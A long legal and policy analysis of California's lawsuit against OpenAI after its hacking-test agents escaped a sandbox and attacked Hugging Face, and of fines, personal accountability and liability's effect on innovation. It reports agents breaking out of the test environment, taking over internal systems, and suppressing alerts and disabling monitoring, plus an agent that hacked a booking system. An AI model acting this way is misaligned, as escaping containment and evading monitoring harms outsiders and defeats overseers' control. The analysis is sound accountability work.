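A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state fears for power grids, hospital systems and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

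This claim is more difficult because the July attack damaged one company, and no hospital lost power. The California Attorney General tries to show a wider threat by pointing to other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases of health information, and by arguing that almost anything connected to the internet could be attacked next. But a small risk to everybody does not clearly interfere with everybody's rights.

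Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of a lawful product. That reasoning would be less useful to OpenAI, because California objects mainly to how the company ran its tests, and a dangerous activity that escapes from a company's premises is closer to a traditional nuisance than a sale is.

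### Whether the attack was foreseeable

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, removed their protections anyway, and tested them in an environment they could break out of. It also says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and, in the weeks before July, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

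The decade of warnings is weak evidence, since a company can expect AI to become good at hacking without knowing that its own package store has a flaw. What staff saw in May, June and early July is much stronger evidence, because by then agents had already reached the internet and taken over Artifactory.

The phrase "ignored or missed" combines two accusations, since staff can ignore only a sign they have noticed. The difference may not matter under the Unfair Competition Law, but it could matter for the nuisance claim, because the court in the lead paint case required proof that the companies actually knew of the danger. OpenAI can argue that the leaders of its detection and response work did not know about the message board. California can answer that the law usually treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

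The complaint also has a weak point. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led staff to stop the test, and they found the connection with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI will probably point this out, though it does not help the company much, because the attack was over by then.

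### Safety promises and practice

California argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from causing damage outside. But the state says the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

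OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' reasoning did not cover the hacking tests, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. The result will depend on the exact wording and date of each promise. A general statement that OpenAI monitors its models might be true of ChatGPT without applying to a research test. A specific statement about sandboxes would be much harder to defend.

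The state also relies on OpenAI's later disclosures. According to Boone, the complaint cites an October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. These disclosures are good evidence that the danger continues but poor evidence of deception, since OpenAI was telling the public about the problem. The disputed count of more than 80 incidents, compared with the 27 OpenAI had made public, is better evidence of deception if the two figures measure the same thing.

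### What California wants the court to do

According to Xinhua, California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

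If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

If a court found that OpenAI had misled people, it could count the misleading messages as violations instead of the escapes. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million. At the full $2,500 each, a $1 billion penalty would require 400,000 violations. But judges also have to consider how serious the misconduct was, and a misleading safety page that few customers read is less serious than a misleading brochure for a medical implant.

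Having to surrender profits is probably a limited threat to OpenAI. The company never sold the research model behind most of the attack, so the state would have trouble showing what it earned from testing the model. Hugging Face would probably receive nothing from the case, because the lawsuit does not seek compensation for its losses.

The orders could have a larger effect. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor every hacking test as it happens, prove that a test environment has no route to the internet, and have a senior person approve any restart after a security incident. No American law on frontier models requires any of this. An order would also cover models still in testing, the stage at which the EU's rules are in dispute. KQED notes that OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company was already tied to an agreement with Bonta, but a court order would let a judge enforce the state's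 demands.

A company can pay far more for breaking an order than for the conduct that led to it. Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 without paying a fine, but had to accept an order about how it handled users' data. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. California's penalties are lower. A company that intentionally breaks an order under the state's Unfair Competition Law can be fined up to $6,000 a day for a continuing violation, and a judge can also punish it for contempt of court.

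A court order telling OpenAI to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, whereas a detailed list of controls could be out of date within a year. The court could appoint an outside expert to check OpenAI's tests and suggest changes, which would also help a judge unfamiliar with how AI systems are tested.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singled the company out. He also pointed to its work since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. These improvements cannot make earlier promises true, but they are more relevant to the court orders, because a court that thought OpenAI had fixed the problem might see no need to intervene. The October announcement about disabled monitoring makes it harder to argue that the problem has been fixed.

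### Maximum fines and developers' revenue

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion at OpenAI and about $17 billion at Anthropic for the three months to September, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's figure works out to about $109 million a day, which the table compares with the maximum fines.

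| Law | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI takes to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | $400,000, counting 80 incidents and two defendants | 5 minutes |
| California, SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
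| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 minutes; 40 minutes |
| EU, AI Act | Breaking the duties on general-purpose models, or refusing information or access | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

The comparison exaggerates how little the state fines mean, because revenue is not profit and a company can commit several violations, but the fines are still very small. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by leaving out a safeguard that its framework promises. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if detection were certain. At OpenAI's current revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.2 billion, so a developer of that size would lose money on average by leaving out the safeguard if the chance of that fine were above roughly 0.4%.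 But a fine imposed now would be much smaller, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and OpenAI's revenue was about a third as high a year ago.

American legislators considered higher fines. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. New York made a similar reduction. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), set a $10 million maximum for violating one of its sections.

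Modest fines are arguably reasonable when a law mostly concerns documents, since a late report does not deserve a nine-figure penalty. But both states apply the same low maximum when a developer breaks its own safety framework, which could be far more dangerous than filing late. In California, only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), so Hugging Face could not do so itself.

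### The federal, European and nonprofit actions

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

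The FTC is still gathering evidence and has not announced a case against either company. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so any case would probably end in an order, as Facebook's did in 2012. Large fines would be possible only if the company later broke that order.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Commission can impose the highest fines, but it has few people to build a case. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit evaluating the most advanced models has 36 employees, and that the AI Office had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office had too few resources for its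 tasks.

Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue both that the Act does not cover models in testing and that the Commission should not fine it for anything that happened before that date. The second argument would not apply to the takeover of the German wiki if that happened after 2 August.

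On 12 November in San Francisco, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

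The suit is at a very early stage, and its chances look poor. Private parties can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, a condition that does not apply to Bonta. The nonprofits may meet this condition, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting staff time to fight a harmful practice. But their request to stop an entire industry is much harder for a judge to grant than Bonta's request for changes at one company, which is based on events that have already happened.

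### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

If a person had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have an ordinary hacking case. To commit one of the main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person must intentionally enter a computer without permission, or knowingly send harmful code and intentionally cause damage. One offence covers damage caused recklessly, but the entry must still be intentional.

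An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot treat its goals as criminal intent. A company's intent normally comes from employees acting on its behalf, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Employees had told the agents to attack a practice target. On the known facts, OpenAI may have been careless, but it did not commit a crime that requires intent.

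Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against a bank whose employees each knew some of the facts about unreported cash withdrawals. A jury could similarly combine what OpenAI's different teams had seen by early July. That would show the company knew of a danger, but not that it intended the break-in. The law can also treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it, but failing to pass on a warning is not deliberate avoidance.

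President Trump's executive order of 2 June doesn't change this, because an order about prosecution priorities cannot remove the intent requirement from an act of Congress. It directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains, and it names the laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those laws fit cases like that of the state-sponsored hackers who tricked Claude into helping them.

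Congress could create an offence that does not require intent, as it already has in food law. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 because rats had contaminated food in one of the chain's warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the contamination, not that he intended it or took part in it.

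Applying that rule to AI would be too harsh, because a food company knows how to keep rats out, but nobody yet knows how to reliably keep an agent within its limits. An offence of recklessness would be fairer. It could apply to someone who learns that agents have left a test environment, has the power to stop the test, and lets it continue without checking whether outsiders are at risk.

### Which people the lawsuits name

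*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta used his press conference to reject any attempt by OpenAI to blame its machines, saying that whoever builds and runs them must "accept the responsibility for their actions". His complaint names the two organisations but no individuals. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add defendants it cannot yet identify.

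Florida's June lawsuit over harms from ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI companies and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for conduct the office calls reckless and wilful. The National Law Review describes this as going "one giant step further" than an ordinary product liability case.

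Alabama is investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names Altman in its title, but the subpoena it announces demands a response from OpenAI.

Naming the chief executive is simple and attracts attention. It also matches one of Bovens's four answers to the problem of many hands, which is to hold the person at the top responsible for what everyone below does. But executives are not normally liable for everything their companies do. Florida will have to show what Altman himself did or approved, and in the July case there is no public evidence of whether he knew about the restart.

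### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

When authorities punish an individual, they may choose the person closest to the accident instead of the person with the most control over it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators found that Vasquez had been watching a television programme on her phone.

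The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was in control, and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Five days before the crash, a manager had warned executives by email about the programme's safety.

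The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators had contributed. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

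In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for a failure even though they had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

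Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a machine that usually worked, and people are known to be bad at such tasks. Unlike Vasquez, the company could have changed the braking, the software or the number of people in the car.

At OpenAI, the people most likely to end up in this position are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop. Their advice was poor, and their names are probably in the records. But they worked under rules that did not make clear who could stop a run, and they had not chosen the test, removed the filters or decided that nobody needed to monitor the agents' reasoning. Punishing only them would not address those decisions.

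### Named managers in British finance

British banking law tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry, requires firms to make a named person responsible for each important function. Regulators must approve these managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

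If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up which manager was responsible for that part of the business. It can penalise the manager if it proves that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the violation. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they took such steps, but dropped this requirement after the industry objected.

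A case from the bank TSB shows how the regime treats a technical failure. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied too much on a supplier's assurances that the system would be ready, without making sure that the bank checked them properly. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access raises a similar question about who at Anthropic had the job of checking the connection.

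Under the regime, OpenAI would have had to name in advance a manager responsible for containing its tests. After the breach, an investigator could have started with that manager instead of first asking who approved the restart on 7 July. It would not be enough for the manager to say that nobody had told them about the message board. They would have to explain what they had done to make sure that on-call staff would tell them, and they would have a good defence if they had set up a sensible procedure that somebody ignored.

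Under such a regime, a company could name a junior manager who has the title but no power to delay a test, and who would then take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Regulators would need to check that the named person controlled the budget and could overrule the researchers. British regulators have fined few senior managers. They also supervise banks every day, and no American agency does this for AI developers. A state could begin more modestly by requiring each safety framework to name the person who can stop a test and the person who can approve its restart.

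Some American orders have had a similar effect. Facebook's 2019 settlement required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every three months that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and he could face personal penalties for a false certificate. California could ask for the same certification in its case against OpenAI.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car cannot legally drive itself until a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, has been authorised and takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they remain responsible for things such as insurance and must take over when the car properly signals them to. If the car drives dangerously, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation. A separate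 2018 law requires the car's insurer to pay injured people first, so they do not have to wait for disputes about fault to be settled.

The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give regulators false or misleading information about safety, or to withhold information it should have provided. Managers can be prosecuted as well as the company. If the falsehood is linked to a death or serious injury, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

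Under this approach, the company answers for the driving, whether or not any individual made a mistake, and individuals risk prison mainly for dishonesty. The same division would suit AI developers well. An engineer would not risk prison because an agent found an unknown flaw, but an executive who lied to a regulator by saying that a test was fully monitored would. Under SB 53, the equivalent lie carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the company.

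But the Act would not have protected Vasquez, because the driver's immunity applies only to cars that regulators have authorised. A safety driver remains responsible for a car that is still being tested. British law therefore has the same gap as many AI laws, whose clearest rules apply only after testing ends. A version for AI would have to make the company responsible for its tests from the start.

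### Whether personal penalties make people defensive

Safety specialists have long warned that punishing individuals can make accidents more likely. A manager who fears a fine may avoid putting doubts in writing, ask lawyers to approve every message or discourage staff from looking for problems. Good candidates may refuse the most dangerous jobs, leaving them to people who worry less. Three safety researchers at OpenAI recently lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and some employees there may already be careful about what they say.

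The objection is a persuasive argument against penalties for honest mistakes. If the on-call staff had been prosecuted for their advice on 27 June, the next team might have recorded less about what it saw. Aviation has a confidential reporting system because pilots similarly withheld information when they feared punishment.

The objection is less persuasive against penalties for concealment or for ignoring a known danger. A manager who has to show that they took reasonable steps needs records of those steps, so deleting messages would weaken their defence. If the law also reduced penalties for anyone who promptly reported a problem, staying silent would be riskier than reporting it. A 2020 review by one of Britain's banking regulators gives this reply some support. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so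 the figure is probably too high, but it does not suggest that managers had stopped doing their jobs.

British rules forbid a financial firm from paying a manager's fine, because a rich employer could otherwise make the penalty meaningless. A fine on the scale of Abarca's is unpleasant but not ruinous, and losing the right to hold a senior post may worry a manager more. Prison is best kept for people who lie about safety or knowingly leave others in danger.

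## How accountability affects innovation

Opponents of stricter rules for AI developers often argue that the rules would stifle innovation. This could mean that developers do less research, delay or cancel releases, stop publishing their models' weights, or never enter the market. Rules could have these effects for different reasons. Paperwork and audits cost money whether or not anything goes wrong, and a compulsory review takes time. A company pays damages only after harm occurs, but if it cannot predict them, it may avoid a risky project.

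Each accountability rule affects some activities more than others. A yearly audit would hardly slow research at OpenAI but could take much of a start-up's budget. A rule that made developers pay for any harm that strangers caused with downloaded models would barely affect internal testing but might end open release.

Society would be better off if strict liability led developers to cancel tests and other work that would do more harm than good. The serious concern is that they would also give up work whose benefits outweigh its risks.

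### Liability and research spending

Too few AI cases have reached a verdict for anyone to measure how liability affects AI research, so the best evidence comes from older industries. In a 1993 study, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. A moderate risk of lawsuits may make it worth designing a safer product, while an extreme risk may make it cheaper to leave the market.

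The comparison is weak evidence of causation. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, Viscusi later conceded that causality was difficult to determine. He also noted that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs, so innovation may lead to lawsuits as well as be affected by them.

Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, tested whether liability discourages innovation by comparing American states that changed their laws at different times. Some states capped what patients could recover for pain and suffering, which reduced doctors' liability. Between 1985 and 2005, inventors in those states patented about 14% fewer medical devices, with most of the fall coming after five years. If liability discouraged innovation, they should have patented more. The caps had no effect on patents for non-medical instruments, so a general decline in those states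 is an unlikely explanation.

Medical device patenting fell after malpractice damages were capped, probably because doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and the caps weakened this demand. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery. The numbers of the most and least valuable patents did not fall.

The same could happen with AI where customers are liable for what a system does. A bank that must pay for its chatbot's mistakes will look for a reliable chatbot, and developers will compete to build one. This reasoning does not apply to a developer's own tests, because the victims are strangers and no customer chooses between safe and unsafe tests.

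### When a supplier stops selling

Liability can harm innovation much more when it falls on a supplier with little to gain from the risky product. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied a polymer for the implants and had the money to pay. Large companies then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

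Patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. American inventors also fell behind foreign ones, who could buy from other suppliers. DuPont's own research did not suffer, since implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they were not involved in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. The economists estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding unsafe ones.

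They name AI as a field where this could happen again. A frontier developer sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses. If medical apps produced most of the lawsuits, the developer could refuse to serve them and lose little revenue, while the start-ups that made the apps might have to close. Kahn warns that strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for every failure of a customer's medical app may prefer to sell its own, because it can then control how people use the model.

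An exemption like the one from 1998 would suit cloud companies that only rent out computers, but it would be too generous to AI developers. Unlike DuPont's polymer, an AI model makes decisions, and the developer's training largely determines how it behaves.

### What happens during the lawsuits

Lawsuits can also delay a company's new products while they last. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the firms being sued were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category at issue. Their competitors in that category were also less likely to apply, though the drop was smaller. The firms kept patenting at the same rate, other categories were unaffected, and new product introductions recovered soon after the litigation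 ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

For device makers, then, lawsuits mostly delayed products and made them safer. A seven-year delay would matter more in AI, where a model can be out of date within months. But the lawsuits over ChatGPT, which began in August 2025, have not stopped OpenAI from releasing models. Device makers waited partly because a redesign can look like an admission that the old product was defective. OpenAI updates its models constantly, so it could hardly follow the same strategy.

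The study also supports the worry that AI developers will be reluctant to publish their near misses if they expect doing so to make lawsuits more likely. For 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports of device failures in an undisclosed database. Whether such reports were public substantially affected how likely firms were to face lawsuits.

Viscusi makes a similar point about written risk assessments. A jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a minivan's door latch after lawyers used the company's analysis of the risk against it. In experiments, mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against safety even when it used the government's method. The state laws on frontier models require developers to write this kind of assessment. Legislators could protect developers by providing that a careful assessment is not in itself evidence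 of recklessness, but the protection should not cover a developer that identified a serious danger and ignored it.

Viscusi also found a bias against new products. He asked American state judges to choose between a drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a newer one with a less certain risk, estimated at 1 in 150,000. Most of the judges (57%) preferred the older, more dangerous drug. The same bias might affect an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than a person.

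### The aircraft makers' exemption

Supporters of limits on liability often cite small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered 18,000 in 1978 and 928 in 1994, the year Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of aircraft more than 18 years old. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that deliveries tripled to 2,816 by 2000. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the trade association said research investment had risen by 150% within five years.

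The law probably helped, and the experts GAO consulted considered it the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing. They also credited a strong economy and new schemes for sharing ownership of business aircraft. Production remained far below its 1978 level, and the average price of a piston-engine propeller aircraft rose by 25% after adjusting for inflation.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared accidents before and after aircraft passed the age limit beyond which owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% after the limit, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution. Owners apparently flew somewhat less and changed how they flew.

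This result carries over to AI only where the user controls the danger. The manufacturer had sold the aircraft decades earlier, and the pilot decided whether to take off in bad weather. An open-weight model running on a stranger's computer is similar, but a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers is not. According to AVweb's *GARA*, the aircraft law also leaves manufacturers liable to people who were not on board and in cases where they knowingly concealed information from the regulator. A homeowner can still sue if an old aircraft hits their house, and Hugging Face was in much the same position as that homeowner.

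### Compliance costs, small firms and open models

Nobody appears to have measured and published what frontier developers spend on complying with the new laws. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Compliance checks would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal between 5% and 9% of the system's value, but they were forecasts for products such as recruitment software.

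Many compliance costs are about the same whatever a company's size. If a safety framework, its reports and an audit cost $10 million a year, that would be half the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million, 2% for one that takes in $500 million, and 0.025% for OpenAI at its current rate of about $40 billion. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, shows what can happen to small producers. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterward and the number of new apps fell by half, though some of the apps that disappeared may have had little value.

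Damages can favour large companies. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes in a discussion of defamation by chatbots that OpenAI can afford the best lawyers, expensive insurance and an occasional defeat in court, but newer companies may not be able to. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that broad strict liability would make customers pay twice for protection, once through their own insurance and again through higher prices. That objection is stronger for medical bills, which many people's insurance already covers, than for damage to a business that never bought the product.

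Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. In a case described by Axios, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user could all share the blame. If the model was open, its maker may have earned nothing from this use, which helps explain Kahn's warning. Limiting the maker's responsibility to the decision to release the model would reduce the risk to open-source development.

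European law may already discourage researchers from publishing some harmless work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the Act's exemption for scientific research covers using a model within a laboratory but perhaps not uploading it for other scientists. Sharing a model on a platform such as Hugging Face could count as placing it on the market, even if it is free. The Act has separate exceptions for open-source AI, but a researcher would need legal advice to know which one applied. Yet a company testing tens of thousands of hacking agents in-house has no duties under the narrow reading of the Act. Lawmakers could correct both problems by basing the exemption on what a project might do to outsiders.

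### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). ABC News reported that critics said the bill would "kill California tech" by discouraging developers from investing in large models or sharing open-source software.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the danger of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but his main objection was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models it covered. He thought small, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not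 anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that there was a problem to solve and said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

His criticism of size as a measure of danger is sound. But his alternative, judging a system by where people use it, would have missed the breaches of 2026, because those models were being tested, not used in a hospital or a power station.

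OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have continued to release more capable models since SB 53 took effect, so a modest state law need not drive developers away. SB 1047 could still have harmed innovation, because its penalties were far higher.

### The federal refusal to license AI

The Trump administration has repeatedly chosen speed over compulsory review. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", but the order of 2 June expressly rules out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft requested 90 days of access from developers before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House shelved an earlier version after the industry complained of overregulation, and that the final order requests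 30 days.

The industry's concern about delay was reasonable, since 90 days is longer than OpenAI took to release a new model after the July attack. A licence could also protect established companies, because they have the money to wait and to hire lawyers. But these arguments are about releases, and requiring developers to secure a test environment before launching hacking agents would add far less delay.

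### The push to override state laws

The administration has also tried to remove state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the effort to an executive order of December 2025, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

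A single national rule would help companies that cannot afford to follow 50 different ones. This argument is more persuasive for laws on hiring or lending, which vary widely, than for frontier safety, where the three main state laws are already similar. Overriding these state safety laws before Congress writes a replacement would leave developers with no binding safety rule. Even an unsuccessful challenge may weaken a law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder version in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

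In 2008 the US Supreme Court protected the makers of certain medical devices from many state lawsuits, but only if the devices had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then fell. This exchange is fairer than the one for AI developers, who would get the protection without such a review.

Congress is now considering a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted in June. It would override state AI laws for three years and bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, so negligence claims and California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft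 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In November Trahan proposed that federal law act as a floor, leaving more protective state laws in place. Illinois could then keep its audits. A floor would give companies less uniformity, and someone would have to decide whether, for example, a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition was "more protective".

### What breaches cost the industry

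Breaches can slow research even when no law requires a company to stop, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A serious accident could also turn the public against every developer, including careful ones. Kahn cites a report that top AI executives and researchers consider a major incident inevitable. So far, though, there is little sign that customers have left, and OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack. The concern about lost trust therefore applies more to a future catastrophe than to the breaches that have already happened.

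Bad publicity can also increase innovation. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that news coverage of CT scanner accidents led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce patients' radiation exposure.

### Thresholds and duties that grow with capability

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like those in the state laws, spares a start-up the cost of audits and detailed plans. But a poorly funded company may then train a dangerous model with little supervision and be unable to pay for the damage. California counts the revenue of affiliates to stop a large company from using the exemption by moving the work to a small subsidiary. It would be harder to catch a large company that paid an independent start-up to run its riskiest tests.

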